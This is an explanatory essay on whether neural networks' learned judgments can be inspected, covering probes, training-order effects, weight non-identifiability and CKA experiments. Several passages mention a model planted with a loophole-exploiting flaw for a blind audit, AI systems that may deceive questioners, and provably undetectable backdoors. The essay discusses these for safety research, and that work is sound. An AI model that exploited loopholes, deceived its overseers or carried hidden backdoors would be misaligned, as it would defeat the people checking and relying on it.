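# Whether learned intuitions in AI systems can be inspected for safety

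## What a learned intuition is and what inspecting one would mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a patient's record, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. The numbers that govern the arithmetic come from training on examples, and nobody writes them by hand. Many networks give judgments directly, for example that a photograph shows a horse or that a message is spam. A learned intuition is a disposition, acquired in training, to give a judgment in this way, with no written reasoning that anybody could check. The word "intuition" is an analogy with human judgment, as when a nurse feels that an infant is ill before she can say why. The analogy covers only giving an answer without a derivation, and doesn't imply that a network feels or experiences anything.

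Some language models now write out reasoning before they answer. This only partly solves the problem, because the network still produces each written step ("this rash looks serious") by the same arithmetic, without a derivation.

In ordinary software, a programmer wrote the code for each behaviour, and another programmer can find it. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes his colleague Chris Olah's remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions of growth, and when they look inside the resulting system they find a mass of numbers.

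Suppose a hospital runs a model that reads the note a nurse types at the emergency desk and labels the case "urgent" or "routine". A man of 58 comes in with an aching jaw and nausea, and the model labels his case "urgent" with no explanation. The doctors want to know whether to rely on that label.

### How training produces a judgment

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them, and they stay fixed while the hospital uses the model. For each note, the network uses the weights to compute a new set of numbers from the text, called activations. If a pattern of activations reliably accompanies a property of the input, such as chest pain, researchers call the pattern a representation of that property.

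Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes the structure of a language model for readers from psychology. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each of several dozen layers, it computes an internal state for every token position. A mechanism called attention lets the state at one position draw on the states at earlier positions, but not later ones. The answer comes from the state at the last position after the final layer. If the nurse's note comes before a question about it in the prompt, the note's content can reach the answer only through the positions after the note, so information can be present in the network without reaching the answer.

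Training usually starts from random weights and proceeds by gradient descent. The program takes a small batch of examples, measures with a single number (the loss) how wrong the outputs are, works out for each weight which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves all of them a little that way. In symbols,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ for the next batch, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. (The optimisers that developers use in practice add refinements to this.) The slope $\nabla L$ depends on $\theta_t$, that is, on whatever the earlier batches left behind, so the same record can push the weights one way early in training and another way late. The starting values, the data, their order, the objectives and the optimiser settings together make up the training history.

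For a language model the longest stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Then comes fine-tuning, further training of the already trained model, which developers also call post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model trained on, gives short definitions of the main kinds of fine-tuning, and each has an obvious version in the hospital:

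- Training on demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning) uses pairs of a prompt and a good response, and the model learns to predict the response. The hospital would supply old notes together with the rating that a senior doctor gave.
- Training on preferences uses pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. A doctor would look at two candidate answers and pick the better. Some methods learn from the pairs directly, while others first train a separate "reward model" to imitate the choices and then train against its scores.
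- Training by reward, in its plainest form, lets a fixed rule score each answer as right or wrong. A program might check whether the patient went to intensive care within a day.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in this process. Most outsiders see at most the last one. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, distinguishes "open-weights" releases, in which the developer publishes the final checkpoint, from fully open ones, which also include the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints from every stage. A fully open release gives an outsider much more evidence for studying how a judgment arose.

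### Access, probes and planted flaws

An inspector with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations. One reason to want white-box access is that outputs can mislead. Amodei argues that questioning a system that may be deceiving people is like asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one, because the answer may teach you something but is clearly unreliable.

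The simplest white-box tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. For the hospital model, they would collect activations from several thousand notes, mark which patients had chest pain, and look for a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. If the probe works on new notes, the activations contain information about chest pain. Researchers use other tools to try to follow the model's computation.

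A model's answers may not use information that a probe can detect inside it. Laubrock compared probes with the answers of six openly available base models and their post-trained versions when judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' answers did not, and they often scored the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. A bias toward answering "human" could not produce this ranking, because it would shift all the scores equally and leave their order unchanged. On another task, judging the truth of negated statements, the probes scored at or near the maximum in every model, but the answers of several base models did not reflect the information the probes detected.

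One way to test an inspection tool is to build a model with a known flaw and see whether the tool finds it. Researchers call such a model a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately introduced a problem into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams had to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, some with the help of tools that read the model's internals. This is a blind audit, since the investigators did not know the answer beforehand. Researchers can check a tool's findings against the known flaw, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose during training.

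### Four questions inside one word

People who ask for a model to be "inspected" may want any of four things, and evidence that settles one often leaves the others unresolved.

- Behaviour: what will the model do? Which patients will it call urgent?
- Mechanism: what does it compute now, between the note and the answer?
- Origin: what in the training history produced that computation?
- Soundness: is the judgment right outside the cases that anyone has tested?

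Suppose the hospital tries the model on 5,000 old notes and it agrees with the senior doctors on 97 per cent of them. That is decent evidence of how the model behaves on similar notes, but very little evidence of how it reaches its answers. Nurses at this hospital type fast when they are worried, so the notes on the sickest patients are short. A model that weighs the symptoms and a model that responds to the note's length would agree on nearly all of the 5,000.

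In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), the philosopher Céline Budding observes that a network that sorts cats from dogs correctly conforms to a rule about pointy and floppy ears, and equally to a rule about slitted and round pupils. An odd case, such as a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils, can separate the two rules, but this only gives the tester a better description of the behaviour and doesn't identify its internal cause. Budding also recounts a real case that Lapuschkin and colleagues found in 2019, in which an image classifier labelled horses correctly because the horse pictures in its training set carried a watermark. The test pictures came from the same collection and had the same watermark, so the test score didn't reveal the problem.

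Even if an analyst with white-box access proved that shortness drives the answer, the hospital still wouldn't know how the model came to rely on it. The model may have picked up the cue from the hospital's records during fine-tuning, or from pre-training, where terse language and emergencies often go together. Or a badly chosen reward may have strengthened a faint tendency that was already there. The computation could look much the same in each case, but the hospital would have to correct its records in the first case and its reward in the third.

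Knowing the origin does not settle soundness either, and here there is an experiment. Laubrock added 2,000 authorship judgments of news texts, all correctly labelled, to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries. On chat messages they turned upside down. The origin of the change was known exactly, because the experimenter had put it there, and there was nothing wrong with the labels. Somebody who had read all 2,000 examples and approved every one would still have had to test the chats. (The reverse holds as well: a cue with a disreputable origin can be a good cue. Perhaps short notes go with grave illness in every hospital in the country.)

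The soundness of a learned intuition depends on the world as much as on the model, so even a complete account of the mechanism would not establish whether the intuition is sound. A column in Communications of the ACM on AI and unspoken knowledge cites a study in *JAMA Dermatology* in which surgical ink on the skin next to harmless moles easily misled a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma. An analyst could have listed every cue the system used, including ink, and would still have needed to find out which clinics mark the skin before photographing it.

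The questions are still related. An analyst who finds that the hospital model responds to short notes knows to test it next on a long note about a heart attack, but someone still has to run that test.

### What the human case suggests

People have long relied on judgments they cannot inspect, including their own. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the standard account of this in *The Tacit Dimension*, where he wrote, "We can know more than we can tell." His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives everyday examples. We ride bicycles without being able to say how we keep our balance, and we recognise a face among millions even though any description we could give would fit many other people. He also includes medical diagnosis, because a student can learn the symptoms from a textbook but still has to learn at the bedside how to apply them. Polanyi thought such knowledge could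 be partly described. Studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but he held that they always remain incomplete because the skill also lies in how the parts fit together.

Researchers disagree about whether a network's dispositions count as tacit knowledge. Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. On his definition, a system tacitly knows a rule if the rule is not written down anywhere but describes a real structure inside the system that causes its behaviour. Davies himself denied that neural networks qualify. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) also presents the view of Collins and Thorne, who hold that scientists judge which papers to take seriously using knowledge formed in conversation within small expert groups, and that language models cannot currently access this knowledge. The label matters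 little for inspection, because analysts can look for the causal structure whether or not it counts as tacit knowledge.

Daniel Kahneman had long documented errors of intuition and Gary Klein had long admired the intuition of experts, but in 2009 they reported, somewhat to their own surprise, that they mostly agreed about when to trust it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* describes intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something from memory. Skilled intuition therefore requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and a person who has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting meets these conditions fairly well, but picking stocks does not. A person's confidence is a poor guide because people can't tell their correct intuitions from their faulty ones by introspection. Kahneman and Klein think it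 is safer to consider how regular the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn it.

Their best example is that of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not describe how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which then went into a training programme. The researchers had inspected an intuition, at least in part, and the check at the second hospital was a step towards soundness.

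The worst case is that of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue and did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease he was predicting. His record would have looked superb, and only someone who examined how he confirmed his predictions could have seen that the feedback was flawed. The hospital model can go wrong in the same way. If the training label "urgent" means "this patient went to intensive care", and nurses' first impressions largely decide who goes there, the model learns those impressions and the outcomes appear to confirm them.

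The test that Kahneman and Klein propose looks at how an intuition was formed, and this is the main reason an intuition's origin matters to safety. Whether a long enough record of good results could replace the test is a separate question. The test is also fairly easy to apply to people. For a nurse who can sense when an infant is sick, it is enough to know that she worked for years on a ward where sick infants show signs and the laboratory reports back within days. We don't need a list of the infants she has seen. But this shortcut relies on the natural but unstated assumption that she developed her sense for sick infants from sick infants.

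### Three kinds of distance

That assumption can fail for a neural network. A judgment has a non-local dependence on training when it depends on parts of the training history far removed from the judgment, or on weights scattered across the network. "Non-local dependence" has three senses.

Distance in time means that the judgment depends on early training or on the order of the data, not just on the most recent training steps. The update rule above allows for this, since each step starts from the weights that all previous steps left. Two hospital models could train on the same records in different orders and rate the man with the aching jaw differently. Experiments are needed to measure how large such effects are.

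Distance in content means that data can shape a judgment they look unrelated to. The news texts that inverted judgments about chat messages are a mild example, because the task was the same and only the type of text differed. In the hospital, the equivalent would be a batch of insurance letters that shifted the triage ratings without mentioning any patients in distress. A reviewer who searched the training data for the word "triage" would miss these letters.

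The third sense concerns where the result of training is stored. An engineer can point to the rule in a rule-based program, but a network's individual weights generally do not correspond one-to-one to rules, as Budding notes. Amodei reports that when Anthropic's researchers looked at single neurons in language models, a few stood for recognisable words or concepts, but the great majority responded to an incoherent mixture. This is called superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept and letting the combinations overlap. Using a method for finding such combinations, the researchers identified over 30 million of them in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. An analyst who finds a neuron in the hospital model that becomes active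 at "chest pain" has probably found one of many places that matter for chest pain, and the same neuron probably has several other functions.

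## What the weights alone can reveal about training: the mathematical argument

Suppose the supplier of the hospital's triage model hands over only the finished weights. To find out where the model's judgments came from, an analyst would have to work backwards from the weights to the training history. In general she can't, because different histories can end in the same weights. The history may still matter, because training on the same data in a different order can produce different weights and different judgments. A model with two weights is enough to prove both points.

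### The same data in two orders

Let the model predict a note's urgency score as

$$\text{prediction} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

where $x_1$ is 1 if the note mentions chest pain, $x_2$ is 1 if it mentions breathlessness, and each is 0 otherwise. Training starts from the weights (0, 0) and runs in three phases. Each phase uses a single note and continues until the model fits it exactly.

- Phase A uses a note with chest pain only. The input is (1, 0) and the target is 1.
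- Phase B uses a note with both symptoms. The input is (1, 1) and the target is 2.
- Phase C repeats phase B and always comes last.

If the loss is the squared error, each gradient step changes the weights by some multiple of the input. Phase A can therefore change only $w_1$, and phase B always changes both weights by the same amount. Each phase ends at the nearest pair of weights that fits its note, and one formula gives that point directly:

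$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{y - w\cdot x}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,x$$

Here $y$ is the target, $w\cdot x$ is the current prediction, and $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared inputs.

In the order A, B, C, phase A takes the weights to (1, 0). The model then predicts 1 for the note with both symptoms, which is 1 too low, so phase B adds a half to each weight. In the order B, A, C, phase B takes the weights to (1, 1). Those weights already give the right score for chest pain alone, so phase A changes nothing.

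| Order | After phase 1 | After phase 2 | After phase 3 | Prediction for chest pain only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| B, A, C | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |

Both finished models fit the last note exactly, so testing them on that note alone would show no difference between them. But they give different predictions for a patient with chest pain alone, and the first model gets that patient wrong even though it trained on that exact case earlier.

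*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) analyses this procedure for linear models of any size. When a model learns two tasks in turn, the second leaves the first intact if their inputs point in the same direction or at right angles. After a single pass, the damage is greatest when the inputs are 45 degrees apart, as (1, 0) and (1, 1) are. With more tasks the damage can be worse, and the paper constructs sequences of tasks after which the model has lost almost everything it learned earlier.

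The order matters less if training keeps returning to the same data. If phases A and B alternate, the prediction for chest pain alone at the end of each round goes 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on towards 1. Evron and colleagues proved that predictions converge in this way for any two tasks that a single set of weights can fit, though convergence can be very slow when the tasks are nearly alike. They also found that random orders cannot cause lasting forgetting of this kind. That is somewhat reassuring about data that developers shuffle thoroughly, but less so about pre-training followed by fine-tuning, which is usually a sequence of large blocks that runs once.

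### Directions that the data do not constrain

Each training step changes a linear model's weights by a multiple of some training input, so the total change is a combination of the training inputs. The weights keep their starting values in any direction at right angles to all of those inputs, however long training lasts.

If the small model starts at (0, 0.7) instead of (0, 0) and is trained on phase A only, it ends at (1, 0.7). A patient who is breathless without chest pain then gets a score of 0.7, although no training note mentioned breathlessness. The score comes entirely from the starting value, which in practice is usually a random number. Tests on notes like those in the training data would never expose this problem.

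How much of this carries over to deep networks depends on how far training moves their weights. For small movements away from the starting weights $\theta_0$, the output of any smooth network is approximately

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

This is a linear model again, with the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ in place of the input. Evron and colleagues note that results about linear regression apply to deep networks in this "neural kernel" regime, which idealises very wide networks whose weights barely move. A network that learns new representations is outside this regime because its gradients change during training. Developers also often shrink all the weights slightly at each training step, which gradually erases starting values that the data do not maintain.

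There is therefore no theorem that a large language model ends training at the nearest weights that fit its data, or that the effects of training order fade at a known rate. The example proves only that a perfect fit to the latest data doesn't remove the influence of order.

### Different data, the same weights

Training the two-weight model from zero on the single input (1, 1) with target 2 gives the weights (1, 1). Training it from zero on (2, 2) with target 4 gives the same weights, because both examples require $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ and both change the two weights equally. An analyst cannot tell from these weights which example the developer used.

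The order B, A, C also ended at (1, 1). In that order, the model already predicted the right score when phase A's note arrived, so the error was zero and the weights did not change. She therefore cannot tell from the final weights whether phase A took place at all. The same is true of any example that a model already predicts exactly.

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for two-layer classifiers whose hidden units each output a weighted sum of the inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. After very long training, the weights of such a network approach a weighted sum of contributions from the examples nearest the boundary between the two classes. An analyst can write this as a set of equations and search for examples that satisfy them, but many sets of examples do. She can merge two examples into one between them if they have the same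 label and activate the same hidden units, or split one example into two on either side of it, and the equations still hold. If the real data leave some direction unused, the substitutes can lie as far from the real examples as she likes. Images of handwritten digits come close to this, since most of their pixels are black. The theorem shows that the substitutes satisfy the equations as well as the real data do, but not that training on them from scratch would lead to the same weights.

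*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) concludes that, with the standard method of training on small batches, two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights. The paper is about machine unlearning, in which a developer removes the influence of someone's data from a model. If the same weights can arise with and without a patient's record, nobody can prove from the weights that the developer left the record out. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to examine the training process. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, identifies the same weakness in methods that compare weights.

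The conclusion is less severe for safety than it sounds, because the central proof compares datasets drawn from the same source, which would be similar in kind. The analyst could not establish which patients' notes the supplier used, but she might still establish that the notes came from emergency departments, or that short notes tended to be labelled "urgent". She usually cares more about these general facts than about which patients were included.

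Exact substitutes are also rare, even when infinitely many exist. In the two-weight model, the single examples that lead from zero to (1, 1) are those of the form $(c, c)$ with target $2c$. These form a line in a three-dimensional space, and an example picked at random would almost certainly miss it. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that in linear regression and in one-layer networks, the volume of the set of substitute data shrinks in proportion to the error that the checker tolerates. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, add that real data must obey rules, such as pixel values lying between 0 and 255. They found that infinitely many substitute batches may exist in theory while valid ones are hard to find, and they conjecture that the search may be computationally infeasible even for simple linear classifiers. In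 the hospital example, each entry records only whether a symptom is present, so (2, 2) isn't a possible note. An analyst who knows this can discard it, but she still can't decide whether phase A happened.

### Different weights, the same behaviour

Different lists of weights can also produce the same outputs. A hidden unit in a network has incoming weights, which determine when it becomes active, and outgoing weights, which determine what effect it has. If two units in the same layer swap positions, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the list of weights changes. The network still gives the same output for every input, because the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. A layer of 1,000 units can be arranged in 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 ways, a number with more than 2,500 digits.

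Training preserves this relabelling symmetry. If two runs use the same data in the same order and their starting values differ only by an exchange of units, their finished weights differ by the same exchange (apart from rounding errors). Which unit learns to respond to chest pain therefore depends on arbitrary starting values. In the hospital model it is unit 412, but unit 412 in a second run may do something else. An analyst who subtracted one set of weights from the other could find a large difference between two models that behave identically.

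Relabelling does not conceal anything about behaviour, and in principle she can undo it by matching up units that do the same job. (Analysts can also disagree about which circuit, or subset of a network's parts, carries out a behaviour in one fixed set of weights, but that problem has other causes.)

In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) use a model that computes $a \cdot b \cdot x$ as an even smaller example of how distance between weights can mislead. The settings $a = 1, b = 6$ and $a = 2, b = 3$ both give $6x$. But if $a$ is 1,000, a change of only 0.01 in $b$ changes the output for $x = 1$ by 10. They also found that small random changes to the first layer of five pretrained models lowered accuracy and altered predictions.

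They conclude that developers should stop trying to match the weights of a model that never saw the data, and should instead guarantee something about outputs, such as an upper limit on how often a model produces harmful content. This is sensible for many purposes, since a patient whose details leak gains little from knowing the history of the weights. The leading example of such a guarantee is conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a set of labelled cases to calculate how many answers a model must output to include the right one with, say, 95 per cent probability. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. A hospital that asks where a judgment came from is often worried about cases that don't meet this condition, such as patients from a new clinic where nurses write notes differently.

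### Counting bytes

No method could recover the whole training corpus of a large model from its weights, because the weights are too small to hold that much information. Suppose an open model has 7 billion weights of two bytes each, or 14 gigabytes, and its developer trained it on 6 trillion tokens of about four bytes each, or 24 terabytes. The corpus is then about 1,700 times as large as the weights.

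That comparison overstates the number of plausible corpora, because text is repetitive and most possible 24-terabyte files are gibberish that nobody would train on. The size of the corpus after good compression is a better guide. Even a generous tenfold compression leaves 2.4 terabytes, about 170 times the size of the weights. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities, so there are roughly $2^{19\text{ trillion}}$ plausible corpora but at most $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ settings of the weights. Even if the code, the starting values and the rule for ordering the data are fixed, a vast number of corpora must, on average, produce each setting of the weights.

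The argument rules out only recovering all the training data. Fourteen gigabytes of weights could hold thousands of books word for word, and a single bit is enough to record whether a particular letter was in the data. The argument also doesn't rule out recovering a small fine-tuning set in full. If the hospital supplied 20,000 notes of about 1,000 bytes each, they would total 20 megabytes, one 700th the size of the weights. But weights with room for information don't necessarily contain it. Two weights stored as ordinary computer numbers have more than enough digits to record whether phase A took place, yet after training in the order B, A, C they contain no such record.

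### What an analyst can still learn

An analyst cannot recover a unique training history from the weights alone, but she may still be able to exclude some histories. Suppose she finds the weights (1.5, 0.5) and knows that training started from zero and followed the rule above. The note with both symptoms cannot have been the only training example, because it would have left the two weights equal. Several histories remain possible, including phase A followed by phase B, and training on the single example (3, 1) with target 5. She can discard the single example if she knows that entries are 0 or 1.

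In small networks, partial recovery can go much further. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, trained classifiers with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 500 images each, with tasks such as separating odd from even digits. They then searched for images that satisfied the equations for the end of training, and in some cases recovered a significant fraction of the training set. It helped that they had more equations than unknowns. The digit classifier has about 1.8 million weights, each of which supplies one equation, while 500 images of 784 pixels contain only 392,000 unknown values. The 7-billion-weight model above has far fewer equations than unknowns, with more than 800 tokens for each weight. Even in the small networks, the method can recover only images near the classifier's boundary.

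Prior knowledge explains why this result disagrees with the proof that substitutes are everywhere. Haim and colleagues used the fact that pixel values lie in a known range. Refael and colleagues repeated the attack with less and less such information. On artificial data, their searches all satisfied the equations about equally well, but the recovered examples lay further from the real ones as the initial guess about the data's scale got worse. On photographs, the reconstruction failed completely when they shifted all the training pixels by a large amount unknown to the attacker. Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Training Data Reconstruction* that a realistic reconstruction may not be a real training example. An inspector of the hospital model would know a good deal about what medical notes look like, so she would be better placed than an attacker with no prior knowledge.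 She would still need independent evidence that a reconstructed note was genuine.

The limit is stronger when a trainer deliberately hides behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions and for certain simple kinds of network, a malicious trainer can plant behaviour that no efficient test can detect, even with the weights and the training data. This rules out an efficient tool that finds every fault in every network. But nobody designed the hospital model's reliance on short notes to resist detection. The theorem covers only the worst case, so finding out how hard such ordinary faults are to detect requires trials of actual tools.

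Checking a history that someone else supplies is also much easier than recovering one. If the supplier keeps the code, the data, their order and the random seeds (the numbers that fix every random choice in the run), an analyst can replay the training run and compare the result with the delivered weights. If a supplier claims that the small model was trained from zero on A, B, C but delivers the weights (1, 1), the claim is false. Delivering (1.5, 0.5) would support the claim but not prove it, because other data could produce the same weights. For realistic networks, Suliman and colleagues found that existing methods of substituting false data produce errors often several orders of magnitude larger than the small differences between two runs of the same computation. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a verifier would also have to supply the random numbers or obtain proof that the trainer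 had drawn them honestly.

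## Experiments that change the order or starting point of training

In the two-weight example, the order of three notes changed the finished model. This proves that order can matter, but it doesn't show how much it matters in a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, or whether long training on the same final data would erase the difference. To find out, researchers train the same network several times and change one part of its training history.

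### Two orders with the same ending

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, varied the order of training for a small image classifier with about 420,000 weights, using the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights. One trained on the digits 0 to 4 for ten passes through the data, then on 5 to 9 for another ten. The other trained on the same two sets in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same batches for the same number of updates.

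A network that has just learned the digits 5 to 9 does badly on 0 to 4, so without that shared final phase Mutlu would mostly have measured which digits came last. Mutlu counted a pair of networks as matched in behaviour at the first checkpoint where both got at least 97 per cent of the test images right and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Mutlu next compared the matched networks' activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), because the relabelling symmetry makes weights a poor basis for comparison. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for this purpose and showed that it could match corresponding layers in networks with different starting weights, where earlier measures failed.

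To calculate CKA, an analyst shows the same inputs to both networks and records the activations of one layer in each. Call the two sets of activations $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's average. For each network, the analyst then works out how similar every pair of inputs looks in that layer, by multiplying their activations unit by unit and adding up. CKA measures how well the two resulting tables of similarities agree, and it reduces to

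$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is 1 if the two tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Exchanging units, or multiplying all activations by the same number, makes no difference.

Suppose one hospital model has a single unit, which gives +1 for notes that mention chest pain and −1 for the rest. A second model has the same unit and another that gives +1 for short notes and −1 for long ones. For four notes, one for each combination, the numerator is 16 and the denominator is 4 × 5.66, so CKA is 0.71. Anyone can read chest pain equally well from both models, and both may label every note the same way, but the second also represents note length.

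Mutlu's history score is 1 minus the average CKA of two layers, measured on 2,000 test images. Zero means perfect agreement.

| Comparison | Pairs | History score | Predictions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| When accuracy first matched | 16 of 20 | 0.139 | 3.1% |
| After 10,000 shared updates | 20 | 0.153 | 2.7% |
| After 50,000 shared updates | 5 | 0.190 | 2.9% |
| Upright and rotated digits, when accuracy first matched | 5 of 5 | 0.162 | 3.2% |

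The score did not fall after fifty thousand updates, or about 128 passes through the shared data. It rose in four of the five pairs, though Mutlu considers five pairs too few to claim that it grows. The last row comes from a control in which both early phases contained all ten digits, upright in one and rotated 90 degrees in the other. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the two phases teaching different labels.

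After 10,000 updates, the two networks in a pair got on average 1.4 and 1.5 per cent of the test images wrong, and they disagreed on 2.7 per cent. They would have disagreed on 2.9 per cent if they had never failed on the same image. If the error and disagreement figures refer to the same images, the networks had nearly the same accuracy but made mostly different mistakes.

Neither training order had destroyed information about the digits. Mutlu froze the networks at 10,000 updates and trained fresh probes on their last hidden layer. With 500 labelled examples of each digit, the probes' accuracy differed by 0.09 percentage points on average, well inside the half-point margin Mutlu had set in advance. With only 50 examples of each digit, the gap was 0.58 points in favour of the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first, so the information was slightly easier to extract from them.

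One possible cause is units getting stuck at zero. The units in these networks output zero for any negative input, and a stuck unit receives no gradient, so it can't change. Mutlu replaced them with units that let a small negative signal through, and trained both versions at a slightly lower learning rate. After 50,000 updates, the version with the new units had the lower score in all five pairs, averaging 0.115 against 0.155. Five pairs is again a small sample, and the new units also change training in other ways.

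### How much weight the history score can bear

In this single-author paper, Mutlu studies small networks trained on handwritten digits and presents the results as showing that the effect exists, with no claim about its size in large models. A more important limitation than the scale is that Mutlu reports no score for pairs that saw the digits in the same order and differed only trivially, such as in how the images were shuffled. Such pairs might also score 0.14. If so, the finished networks would still depend on their early training, but the score would reflect a general sensitivity to small disturbances rather than a specific effect of learning 0 to 4 first.

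The number is also hard to interpret. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, so a score of 0.139 does not mean that the networks are 14 per cent different. In the example of the four notes, a second unit with activations of 0.77 instead of 1 would produce about the same score, although that unit represents a whole extra property of the input. The score can also be large when little has changed. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a demonstration in which researchers shifted the activations for a single input in one of two identical representations. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes were as easy to separate as before.

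### The same picture from two different networks

A test set covers only some of the possible inputs, so Mutlu's networks could differ inside because they behave differently on untested inputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using networks whose entire behaviour fits in one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every position draws an image. Plotting a single hidden unit's output at every position likewise shows everything that unit does.

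Their main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked as parents for the next generation. Nobody was aiming for a skull. Its early ancestors developed left-right symmetry, later ones looked something like a face, and the skull came after that. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered network that computes the same thing. They then gave the layered network new random weights and trained it by gradient descent, and it learned to reproduce the skull almost perfectly.

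The two networks have little in common internally. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network's internal patterns are fragmented and become symmetrical only at the output. When the researchers varied single weights in the evolved network, the mouth opened or one eye winked. Varying single weights in the trained network distorted the skull in meaningless ways. The same structure could in principle be present in the trained network as combinations of units, but varying many weights at once in random directions gave similar results.

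Based on this and two other images, they propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. It holds that training towards a fixed objective tends to split what should be one concept into separate, redundant pieces (fracture) and to make things that should be independent interfere with each other (entanglement). They compare the result to spaghetti code, in which a programmer has copied the same logic into many places.

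The experiment shows that networks can behave identically on every input yet have very different internal structures. It is weaker evidence about the order of learning, because the evolved network also grew from a small one, was produced by a different search method and depended on human taste. Kumar and colleagues mention earlier work in which the same evolutionary method, given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, produced more bloated networks than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than the method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of order either.

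For language models, the hypothesis remains a conjecture. Kumar and colleagues argue that a model learns arithmetic and calculus at the same time in pre-training, so it may develop a separate, makeshift arithmetic for calculus. Their evidence is mostly uneven behaviour. GPT-3 always answered 9 when asked to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but always answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 gets both right, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether its arithmetic became unified or more data covered the gaps. Errors like GPT-3's are consistent with fracture, but could have other causes. They also can't test the most worrying part of the hypothesis, that a model may be fractured even where its answers are correct. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data or a different architecture might fix the problem.

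### Whether training erases its starting point

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the size of the random starting weights instead of the order of training. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With plain gradient descent in small steps, every version fitted at least 99.5 per cent of the training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent for the smallest starting weights to 58.6 per cent for the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the training images left this gap almost unchanged.

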